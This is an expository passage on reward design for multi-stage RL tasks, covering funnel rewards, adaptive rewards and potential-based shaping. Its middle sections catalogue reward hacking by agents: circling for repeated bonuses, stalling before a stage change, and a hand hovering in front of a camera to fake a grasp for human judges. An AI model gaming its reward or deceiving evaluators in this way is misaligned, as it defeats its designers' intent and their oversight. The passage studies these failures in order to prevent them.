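Here $\rho(s_t)$ is the robustness of the current requirement, such as "be at $A$", and $\rho_{\max}$ is its highest possible value. The width starts at $w_0$ and shrinks towards $w_\infty$. The reward is positive when the robot is inside the funnel and negative when it is outside. The designer picks a moment $t^*$ by which the robot must meet the requirement, and sets the rate of shrinking to

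$$l = \frac{1}{t^*}\ln\frac{w_0 - w_\infty}{\rho_{\max} - w_\infty}.$$

This makes $w(t^*)$ equal to $\rho_{\max}$, so from then on the robot stays inside the funnel only if its robustness is positive. For "always, from $a$ to $b$", $t^*$ is $a$. For "eventually, between $a$ and $b$", the designer can choose any $t^*$ in the interval. When one requirement follows another, a new funnel starts at the end of the first interval.

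Suppose the corridor has 12 cells, and the robot must visit $A$ within the first ten moves and be at $B$ from move 32 to move 40. The robustness of being at $A$ is 0.5 minus the distance to $A$, and likewise for $B$. The reward then simplifies to the allowed distance minus the actual distance, to $A$ for the first ten moves and to $B$ after that. With $w_0 = 10$, $w_\infty = 0.01$ and $t^* = 10$, the allowed distance to $A$ is 10 at the start, 5.5 after two moves and 0.5 after ten.

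A robot that walks straight to $A$ barely stays inside the funnel. If it starts one move late, it is outside the funnel from move 2 to move 6 and earns negative rewards, although it still reaches $A$ two moves before the deadline.

Adding up the rewards causes a worse problem. The allowed distance depends only on the time, so in runs of equal length it contributes the same amount to every plan. The best plan is therefore the one with the smallest discounted sum of actual distances:

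| Plan | Discounted sum of distances |
|---|---|
| Stay at $A$ until move 10, then go to $B$ | 43.0 |
| Touch $A$ on move 7 and turn back at once | 34.8 |
| Stop in cell 3 for one move, then turn back | 34.4 |

The last plan has the highest return but never reaches $A$. Only the first plan stays inside the funnels throughout. A robot that always stays inside them completes the mission, but maximising the sum of the rewards doesn't guarantee that it will stay inside. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee and that the evidence for it is empirical.

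The experiments are more encouraging than this example. In one, a simulated pendulum had to stay upright from step 400 to step 700, then hold two other angles in later intervals, and the trained policy met all three requirements. In another, a mobile robot had to reach two regions in turn. It was trained once with the funnel and once with only the robustness values, and it did not learn the task without the funnel. As long as all runs have the same length, removing the funnel can't have changed which policy was best, so the difference probably came from the learning process.

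The funnel affects the best policy when two requirements overlap in time, because the agent then receives the lower of the two rewards and the funnel widths help determine which is lower.

Saxena and colleagues also compared their funnel method with an earlier one based on flags. The robot had to stay within distance 1 of a point for 200 time steps. It completed the task with both methods, but the funnel method kept a much larger margin, with a lowest robustness of 0.938 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.102 for the flag method. This result is not surprising, because the flag method did not take robustness into account. The task also had only one region, so it doesn't test how well either method handles the change from one stage to the next.

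### What the policy must see

Suppose the designer uses the one-flag reward and the flag works perfectly, but the robot observes only its cell. As with a fixed reward, a deterministic policy without memory can't visit both locations, so it can earn at most 0.735, by going to $A$ and stopping.

Choosing at random helps a little. If the robot always steps right out of $A$ and goes left or right with equal probability in the cells between $A$ and $B$, it reaches $A$ before $B$ in 30 per cent of runs. It then needs 100 moves on average to get from $A$ to $B$. If it goes left with probability 0.6 instead, it reaches $A$ first in 72 per cent of runs, but the trip to $B$ then takes 630 moves on average. If the robot can see the flag, it reaches $A$ first every time and the trip takes ten moves.

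Hiding the stage also disrupts learning. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. It would have a single estimate for stepping right from cell 11, which mixes unrewarded steps taken before a visit to $A$ with rewarded steps taken afterwards. The mixture depends on how often the current policy visits $A$ first, so the estimate shifts whenever the policy changes. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that rewards which depend on unobserved history can make such methods unstable or even stop them converging.

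The same applies when the reward depends on time. Saxena and colleagues give the time to both the policy and its value estimates. Without it, the pendulum's policy would have to apply the same torque in the upright position at step 500, when the pendulum should stay there, and at step 900, when it should already be moving to the next angle. An agent with memory might infer the stage or the time from its past observations, but it would have to learn to do this as well as the task.

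### Changing the reward during training

All of these rewards change within a run, but the rules for changing them stay the same throughout training. A designer can also change the rules between runs, based on what the agent has learned so far. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) do this in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* for agents that stop making progress partway through a task.

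One method translates a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula into a finite automaton, whose states serve as the stages. It gives each stage $q$ a distance $d(q)$ from completion, based on how many transitions remain and how specific the events required for each transition are. When the agent moves to a closer stage and can't return to the previous one, it earns a reward equal to the drop in distance.

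In their example, a plan that fails the task earns a higher return than one that completes it. An agent has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. Collecting the orange or blue flag reduces the distance by 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. One plan collects the blue flag on step 10 but runs out of time before collecting the orange one, for a return of $0.9^9 = 0.39$. Another completes the task by collecting the orange flag on step 16 and the blue one on step 20, for a return of $0.9^{15} + 0.9^{19} = 0.34$.

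To correct this, the method checks the success rate after every $N$ training runs. If the rate is below a chosen threshold, it changes the distances by the rule

$$d_k(q) = \begin{cases} d_{k-1}(q) + \theta & \text{if } q \text{ is no closer to completion than the best stage reached} \\ d_{k-1}(q) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $k$ counts the updates, $\theta$ is a number the designer chooses, and the "best stage reached" is the closest stage the current policy reaches. The rule raises the distances on the near side of the obstacle and leaves those beyond it unchanged, so the next step forward becomes more valuable by $\theta$. The agent receives the larger of the original reward and the updated one.

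In the example with $\theta = 100$, the second flag is now worth 101. The plan that completes the task returns 13.85, while the other plan still returns 0.39. In the corridor, the original distances give a reward of 1 for reaching $A$ and another 1 for then reaching $B$. If the robot had learned to stop at $A$, one update would raise the reward for $B$ to 101 and leave the reward for $A$ unchanged.

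Kwon and colleagues also describe a hybrid version that penalises the agent for staying in the same stage. At first this makes the flag example worse, because the plan with the highest return is to walk into the forbidden yellow flag after five steps, which ends the run and stops the penalties. Each update therefore divides the penalty's weight by $\theta$ as well as raising the reward for progress. After one update with $\theta = 100$, the plan that completes the task returns 12.97 and walking into the yellow flag returns $-0.35$.

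With a large enough $\theta$, a finite number of updates provably produces a reward for which some optimal policy makes as much progress as the environment allows. The proof assumes that the agent finds an optimal policy between updates, which neural-network methods rarely guarantee. It also requires $\theta$ to exceed a bound that grows as successful runs become longer or less likely. With a discount factor of 0.9 and runs of 100 steps, the length alone multiplies the bound by about 34,000.

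Kwon and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks: fetching coffee and mail in an office, driving a taxi, touching coloured balls in order, and running with the cheetah-like robot. Each task had an ordinary setting, one with random errors in the agent's movements, and one with an impossible step. They ran each method ten times and compared their approach with three reward-machine methods, including the counterfactual one. Their approach generally learned faster and reached better policies, with a 100% success rate in most of the ordinary settings.

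The advantage was greatest when the task was impossible to complete. The measure there was how many intermediate steps the agent achieved, which is close to what the adaptive rewards encourage. To check whether the reward-machine methods merely lacked such rewards, Kwon and colleagues gave them an added reward of 1 for each intermediate step in the ordinary office and taxi tasks, and performance fell. They suggest that the shaping rewards already in those methods, which can also reward an agent for ending in failure, may have worsened performance.

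Two of the reward-machine methods did better in the office with random movement errors. Kwon and colleagues think their own agent may have settled on the nearest coffee machine, which made the whole route longer. On the cheetah task, a reward of 1 for each step forward did about as well as the adaptive rewards, possibly because the steps there are all the same length.

The designer still has to choose $N$ and $\theta$. When a task is possible, longer gaps between updates help because the agent has more time to learn before its reward changes. When the task may be impossible, Kwon and colleagues recommend more frequent updates and a smaller $\theta$. The best settings therefore depend on whether the task is possible, which the designer may not know in advance.

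## What shortcuts do agents find in rewards for intermediate steps?

An agent with rewards for intermediate steps may collect the same bonus repeatedly, stop just before the reward changes, trigger the reward for a step without doing the step, or accept a penalty to gain a larger reward. Researchers have documented all four. In the corridor example, small changes to the numbers can determine whether a shortcut earns the agent more reward.

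### Collecting a bonus repeatedly

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

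Circling earned reward because only movement towards the goal counted. If the goal is far away, a lap of radius $R$ brings the bicycle $2R$ closer and then takes it $2R$ farther away. A lap is $2\pi R$ long, so circling earns about 32 per cent as much per metre as riding straight at the goal. But riding straight earns nothing more once the bicycle arrives, while circling can earn reward indefinitely. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, so the agent was unlikely to fall off while circling.

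The corridor robot can do the same. Suppose it earns 1 for every move that brings it closer to its current goal, first $A$ and then $B$, and nothing for moving away. Completing the mission gives a return of 11.6, but the robot can get 15.5 by visiting $A$, walking to cell 11 and stepping back and forth outside $B$ forever. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a bonus of more than 8.7 for entering $B$, or subtract 1 for every move away so that the pacing loses slightly more than it earns.

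Bonuses for single events have the same weakness. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts how a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. The case comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that are not differences in potential, a score assigned to each state.

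OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

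How large must the final reward be to prevent such a loop? Let each entry to $A$ pay 1, and let the mission end when the robot then enters $B$. Counting from the move that first enters $A$, stepping out and back in forever is worth

$$1 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 10.3.$$

Going on to $B$ is worth $1 + 0.95^{10}\,b$, where $b$ is the reward for entering $B$, so the robot finishes the mission only if $b$ is more than about 15.5. If $B$ were 20 cells from $A$ instead of ten, $b$ would have to exceed 25.8. A higher discount factor makes the problem worse, because it gives more weight to the rewards the loop keeps producing long after the mission would have ended. At 0.99 the loop is worth 50.3, and $b$ must exceed 54.5 even at the original distance.

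Paying for $A$ only once closes the loop, and a flag or a reward machine can enforce that. The record has to remember which stages the agent has already been paid for, though. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDPG*, trained two-armed robots to assemble AirPods and cook scrambled eggs, using a learned predictor that estimates the current stage $z(o)$ and the overall progress $\phi(o)$ from an observation $o$. The reward for a block of $H$ steps is

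$$r_t = \phi(o_{t+H}) - \phi(o_t) + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[z(o_{t+H}) > z(o_t)] + r_t^{\text{term}}.$$

The first two terms reward the change in progress, the third adds a fixed bonus $\beta$ when the predicted stage rises, and the last depends on whether the whole run succeeds. If the prediction slips back a stage and then recovers, the formula adds $\beta$ again. The progress terms largely avoid this, since a fall subtracts as much as the recovery adds, apart from discounting. Shi and colleagues' training method also keeps the policy close to human demonstrations and successful runs, which makes such loops less likely. Their robot completed the AirPods task in 92 per cent of trials.

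### Stalling before the reward changes

A common way to guide a robot is to penalize it for its distance from the current goal. In the corridor, the reward for each move would be minus the distance to $A$ until the robot reaches $A$, and minus the distance to $B$ after that. This looks harmless because, in either stage, moving toward the current goal reduces the penalty.

The trouble comes at the change of stage. A robot in cell 3 is one cell short of $A$ and loses 1 per move by waiting, a total of 20 if it waits forever. If it enters $A$, its goal becomes $B$, and the distance jumps from 1 to 10. Even if it then walks straight to $B$, it loses

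$$10 + 9(0.95) + 8(0.95^2) + \cdots + 1(0.95^9) \approx 47.5.$$

The best plan is to stand beside $A$ and never enter it. A one-time bonus for entering $A$ can correct this, but the necessary size depends on how far away $B$ is and on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Distance from $A$ to $B$ | Cost of waiting | Cost of going on | Bonus needed at $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 47.5 | more than 27.5 |
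| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 156 | more than 136 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 53.4 | none |
| 0.99 | 20 | 100 | 197 | more than 97 |

Doubling the distance multiplies the bonus by five. A higher discount factor made the repeated bonus more attractive, but raising it to 0.99 removes the original stall without any bonus, because the robot gives more weight to the losses it would keep incurring beside $A$. The stall returns once $B$ is 14 or more cells from $A$.

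A time limit can make the robot stall even without discounting. Finishing the task then brings a total penalty of $10 + 9 + \cdots + 1 = 55$, while waiting brings a penalty of 1 for each move left. With fewer than 55 moves left, the robot gets a smaller penalty by waiting, even though it needs only 11 moves to finish.

The designer can avoid the jump by penalizing the robot for the whole remaining route. The robot has 11 moves left in cell 3, one to $A$ and then ten to $B$, and it has ten left after entering $A$. At the original discount factor, the total discounted penalty for waiting in cell 3 is now 220, while the penalty for going on is still 47.5.

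*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With an earlier version of the reward, the arm would not stack the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. In the final version, the arm earns 0.25 per step for a grasped brick and 1 for a stacked one. If $k$ steps with no reward separated the two, holding the brick forever would be the better plan whenever $\gamma^k < 0.25$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gap of 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds in the simulation, is enough.

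Another remedy is to keep rewarding completed stages. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) describes an earlier method that fixes a finished stage's reward at its maximum, so the agent loses no reward by moving on. But the rewards from early stages grow so large that they dominate learning, and later rewards become hard to tune. The paper's own method instead adjusts the stage rewards during training, and it completed more tasks.

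### Satisfying the measure without doing the step

A reward for an intermediate step needs some test of whether the agent has completed the step. In another failure Popov and colleagues report, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick.

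If the two bricks have the same height, this measure can't distinguish the intended action, stacking the red brick on the blue one, from the easy one, turning the red brick upside down on the table. Both raise its bottom face by one brick height, ignoring the studs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. They warn that conditions like these are easy to leave out.

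Agents can exploit rewards based on video as well as rewards based on height. In a case that Krakovna and colleagues cite, human evaluators watched video to judge whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it.

In a task with several stages, an error in the test for completing one stage also changes which reward the agent receives next. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "stage leakage". When the researchers removed the part of their system that checks the physical state, the reward moved on to the next stage before the robot had a secure grip. Now rewarded for transport, the robot often travelled to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

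This is the same fault as the corridor's faulty sensor for $A$, and more stages mean more tests that each need to be right.

### Accepting a penalty for a larger reward

Designers often enforce a prohibition by subtracting a penalty, but whether the penalty works depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose the corridor robot earns 10 for its first visit to each location, in either order, and loses 5 if it enters $B$ before $A$. Going to $A$ and then $B$ returns 11.8, while going to $B$ and then $A$ returns 9.9, so the penalty is large enough to make visiting $A$ first the better choice.

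If learning is slow, the designer might double both bonuses to encourage the robot. The correct order would then return 23.5 and the forbidden order 24.3. The robot does better to accept the penalty because it can reach $B$ much earlier. To deter the robot, the penalty has to exceed about 30 per cent of each bonus, so raising the bonuses can make an existing penalty too small. Ending the run as soon as the robot breaks the rule is safer here because the robot could no longer collect the bonus at $A$, and the forbidden order would return only 13.5.

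In a challenge to make a simulated skeleton walk at a given velocity, the original reward penalized not moving so lightly that agents stood still, according to one solution in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019). The competitors behind that solution multiplied the penalty by eight and capped it at 12. Since moving at the correct velocity earned 10, standing still now earned slightly less than zero. The competitors also added penalties for faults such as straight knees and crossed legs.

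They used only penalties because agents in their trials had learned to chase the positive rewards for their own sake. Added penalties can only lower the total, so an agent can't use them to get a high return while doing badly on the original reward. But penalties can still change which policy is best. In Kwon and colleagues' flag task, they made walking into the forbidden flag the best plan.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that rewarding a self-driving car for safety and for staying near the centre of its lane may lead it to follow other vehicles at low speed for as long as it can. Each reward is for something a good driver does, but the car can score well on all of them without making much progress.

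Knox and colleagues recommend finding indifference points, where two options have the same expected return, and comparing them with the level of risk that people would accept. For example, if a completed drive returns 10, a crash $-10$ and staying parked 0, the indifference point is a crash on half of all trips, and driving has the higher expected return at any lower crash rate. The three rewards look reasonable, but few designers would choose that threshold.

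### When is a reward hackable?

Researchers call the reward that the agent optimises a proxy if it stands in for the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when a proxy can mislead. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two rewards. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

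$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise it is unhackable, though it can still give two policies the same proxy return when one has a higher true return.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Proxies can also fail when the rooms' true values differ. If those values are 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives 1 for each room ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen has a higher true value than the other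 two combined.

The main theorem shows how rare unhackable proxies are. A reward is trivial if every policy has the same return under it. When neither the proxy nor the true reward is trivial, the proxy is unhackable across all stationary policies, including those that choose actions at random, only if it ranks them all in the same order as the true reward does, even the policies that nobody would want to use.

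Two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must rank all policies the same way. This is easiest to show if an agent may choose its policy at random at the start of a run. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. If an agent follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise, its expected return rises steadily with $\lambda$ under either reward. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore has the same expected return as the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$ under the first reward, and at some $\lambda = \beta$ under the second. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, a mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them is better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the pair hackable. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be equal for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by this shared value.

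A stationary policy's actions can't depend on an earlier coin toss, so the proof for stationary policies instead uses the fact that the expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted.

The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, and Markov rewards, so for a temporal mission the state must include the stage. The theorem also assumes that the set of policies contains every slight variation of at least one policy. It still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets contain such variations too. But if the set is finite, such as the set of all deterministic policies, and at least two of its policies behave differently, then every reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

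This definition is much stricter than requiring only that the best policy be right. If every entry to $A$ again earns 1 and $B$ earns 20, the best plan is to complete the mission, but the proxy still ranks two poorer policies in the wrong order. One steps in and out of $A$ forever and has a proxy return of 7.5. The other completes the mission, but before setting off it stays in cell 9 with a probability of 95 per cent at each move, and its proxy return is 4.9. If the true reward is 1 for completing the mission, their true returns are 0 and 0.23 respectively. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, although an agent that found the best policy would complete the mission.

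Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. The definition also treats the true and proxy rewards symmetrically, so it counts cases where some obscure behaviour has a high true return but a low proxy return. An agent is unlikely to find that behaviour in training, and missing it does little harm.

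*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward when the agent follows the base policy. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if its optimal policy does this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

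In the corridor, the base policy could be a robot that moves at random and sometimes completes the mission. With a reward of 10 for $B$, the optimal policy loops at $A$ and never completes the mission, so the proxy is hackable under both definitions. With a reward of 20, the proxy is hackable only under the stricter one. The looser definition is closer to what most designers worry about, but it is of little use for judging an agent that has not yet learned the optimal policy.

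### Faulty rewards and failed learning

An agent that stops partway through a mission may have found the plan with the highest return, or it may have failed to find a better one. The two cases look alike but need different fixes. Knox and colleagues advise designers who see a pattern of bad behaviour to check whether the reward encourages it. One way is to compare the return of the observed behaviour with that of the intended behaviour, as produced by a demonstration or a simple script. If the observed behaviour earns more, the reward is at fault, and if it earns less, the agent has failed to learn.

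The reward in CoastRunners was clearly faulty, since the boat scored more by circling than any boat could by completing the course normally. In one of the Lego experiments, the arm clearly failed to learn the behavior that earned the most reward. It received 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it, but it learned only to reach and grasp. Holding the brick for all 150 steps of a run could earn at most 37.5, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100.

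Popov and colleagues then improved the results without changing the reward, by starting some runs with the brick already in the gripper. This doesn't affect which action is best in any state, but it lets the arm practise the later part of the task. With these starts, even the simpler reward for grasping and stacking alone produced some policies that completed the task. When they started the arm at random points along successful runs, it needed only the sparse reward for stacking, and every agent they trained learned the task within a million steps.

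The corridor stall can be either kind of failure. At a discount factor of 0.95, waiting beside $A$ is the best plan, and more training will only reinforce it. At 0.99, waiting is no longer the best plan, but the robot may still learn to wait. Entering $A$ immediately raises its losses from 1 to 10 per move, and waiting loses more in total only after 76 moves. A robot that trains in shorter runs never experiences the benefit of entering. This example shows why Knox and colleagues want researchers to publish the discount factor and the length of a time step along with the reward, since the same reward can be sound at one discount factor and faulty at another.

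The survey of autonomous driving gives both explanations for the slow car. It calls the behaviour a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes can't improve although a better one exists, which would make the slow driving a failure of learning. It also says that shaping can change how a reward ranks policies, which would make the reward faulty. For any particular reward, comparing the slow car's return with a good driver's would show which explanation is right.

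A faulty reward can also go unnoticed if the agent learns too poorly to find the shortcut. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and true returns rose together until the true return suddenly collapsed and the proxy return kept rising. They also cite a study of hand-built proxy rewards in nine settings, which found reward hacking in five. A designer who stops training before the collapse may conclude that the reward is sound, then see the agent find the shortcut in a longer run or with a better algorithm.

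## When do intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A designer can add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policy is best, as long as the extra rewards cancel out over a run. Ng and colleagues worked out in 1999 what form such rewards must take. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any number, and the agent receives this shaping reward when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

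$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives $F$ on top of the base reward, the reward the designer had before adding any shaping. According to the theorem, adding $F$ does not change the set of optimal policies, whatever the environment or potential.

If an added reward does not have this form, there is an environment where it makes a worse policy score highest. It may still be harmless in a particular environment, as a small enough bonus often is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

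### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose a run passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \cdots$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The same happens to $\Phi(s_2)$, $\Phi(s_3)$ and so on, so after $n$ moves only two terms are left:

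$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run started. Devlin and Kudenko proved the theorem this way in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), while Ng and colleagues used the equation that links the value of a state to the values of the states after it.

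The argument applies to every policy, not only the best one. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. The shaped reward is also unhackable with respect to the base reward, in the strict sense that Skalse and colleagues define. The bicycle no longer gains by going in circles, because after discounting it loses as much by riding away from the goal as it gains by riding towards it.

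### The corridor with a potential

Let the corridor robot earn a base reward of 1 for entering $B$ after $A$, and let the run end whenever it enters $B$. The potential is minus the distance to the current goal, which is $A$ at first and $B$ after the visit to $A$. When the designer used this distance directly as a penalty, the robot did best to stall in cell 3, one cell short of $A$. With the potential, the moves from there earn these shaping rewards:

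| Move | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in cell 3 | $-1$ | $-1$ | 0.05 |
| Step from cell 3 into $A$ | $-1$ | $-10$ | $-8.5$ |
| Step from $A$ towards $B$ | $-10$ | $-9$ | 1.45 |
| Step from cell 11 into $B$ | $-1$ | 0 | 1 |

Waiting forever earns $0.05/(1 - 0.95) = 1$. Going on loses 8.5 at once, but the ten moves to $B$ earn 9.5 after discounting, so the total is also 1. Going on is therefore better, because the base reward adds 0.60 after discounting when the robot enters $B$ on the eleventh move, and adds nothing for waiting.

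An agent that is still learning may nevertheless settle on a worse policy here. For the first nine moves, a robot that goes on has collected less reward than one that waits. Their totals are equal on the tenth move, and the robot that goes on has more only once it enters $B$. If early attempts usually end before then, the robot may learn to avoid $A$, even though entering it is the best policy.

A better potential is the negative of the length of the whole remaining route. It rises from $-11$ to $-10$ when the robot enters $A$, so that move now earns 1.5, while waiting earns 0.55. Both plans collect 11 in total, so the theorem can't be used to decide which potential is better.

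Ng and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the highest return still available from each state. In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid had to visit four numbered flags and then a goal, in order, and the state recorded which flags it had collected. The potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals completed and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to go directly to the goal. Collecting a flag raises this potential by a fifth of $t$, so completing a stage never looks like a setback.

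If the potential exactly equals the best available return, learning becomes easy. In the corridor, every move on the shortest route then earns a combined reward of zero, and every mistake immediately earns a negative one. Waiting in cell 3, for example, earns −0.03. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

### Conditions that changing rewards tend to break

The potential must be a function of the state, so if it depends on the stage, the state has to include the stage. Shaping subtracts a state's potential from the value of every action in that state. In cell 11, the corridor potential is $-9$ before the visit to $A$ and $-1$ after it, so shaping adds 9 to every action's value before the visit and 1 after it. This keeps the actions in order at each stage, provided the robot can see the stage. Otherwise, its estimates mix the two shifts. If it has mostly tried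 one action before visiting $A$ and another afterwards, the first action's estimate rises by more, and the worse action may look better.

The potential can also change with time. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the theorem still holds if the designer uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

A potential that changes over time is easy to implement incorrectly. Suppose the corridor potential is minus the distance to $A$ until move 19 and minus the distance to $B$ from move 20 on, and a programmer computes both terms of the intermediate reward with the potential that applies after the move. This changes the reward only on move 20, when the old and new potentials fail to cancel. The robot then receives an extra 10 if it was standing in $A$, or loses 8 if it was in cell 11. Discounted to the start of the run, the bonus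 at $A$ is worth 3.8, compared with 0.44 for completing the mission promptly. The robot therefore gets more reward by waiting in $A$ until move 20 and reaching $B$ on move 29 than by finishing on move 17.

With the correct formula, an agent can converge even if the potential never does. Devlin and Kudenko show this using random potentials that keep changing throughout training. Some researchers had argued that an agent could not converge until its reward did.

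Potentials that the agent learns during training need more care. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies an error in a published method that turns any advice into a potential for each pair of state and action. Because this potential depends on the action, it can change how the actions rank unless the agent corrects for it when choosing one. The method corrected for the potential's initial value, which was zero, instead of its current value.

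Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four cells, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route. Correcting the method fixed this, but good advice then made the agent learn more slowly than no advice at all. They got better results by leaving the reward unchanged and having the agent learn from the advice separately. The advice influences which actions the agent chooses, and this influence is gradually reduced to zero.

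The shaping formula must also use the same discount factor as the learner. Designers often reward plain progress, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, but these rewards cancel only if the learner does not discount. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.95, this version gives no reward for waiting in cell 3. Going on gives $-9$ for entering $A$ and 1 for each of the next ten moves, for a discounted return of $-0.78$ including the base reward. Waiting is therefore better than going on again, even though the potential is unchanged.

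### When the run ends

If the run stops after $n$ moves, the cancellation leaves the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, which acts as a bonus or penalty for where the agent finishes. Behboudian and colleagues note that the designer can remove this term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) does the equivalent by subtracting the last potential when the run ends.

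Their example is a care robot that earns 100 if its patient takes medication after lunch. The potential is 0 at the start, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medication. Suppose the designer forgets the subtraction and there is no discounting. A plan that always serves lunch but never gives the medication returns 50. A plan that completes the task in one run out of five, and otherwise achieves nothing, averages 40. Under the base reward alone, the two plans average 0 and 20, so forgetting the subtraction reverses their ranking.

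Handling the end of a run correctly can produce rewards that look absurd. When the corridor robot enters $B$ too early, it moves from cell 11, where its potential is $-9$, and the run ends with a potential of 0, so it earns 9 for the move that ruins the mission. Its shaping rewards over the whole run still total 7, the same as for a robot that completes the mission.

A designer who finds this unacceptable might leave the final potential at $-10$, which adds a penalty for failing. The penalty may be sensible, but it becomes part of what the agent optimises, so the designer should put it in the base reward, where others can see it.

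### Potentials from an automaton

For a temporal task, the designer can define the potential over the stages of an automaton or a reward machine. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged comes from how the potential is built. Using a reward machine does not provide that guarantee by itself.

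Camacho and colleagues assigned higher potentials to automaton states closer to completion and tested this shaping with planning programs. In one set of problems, a student had to pass every course in an order that respected the prerequisites. With four years of three courses each, no planner succeeded in more than 2 of 30 trials without shaping, while every planner succeeded in at least 29 with it. The planners looked only a limited distance ahead, so a reward at the end gave them almost no guidance.

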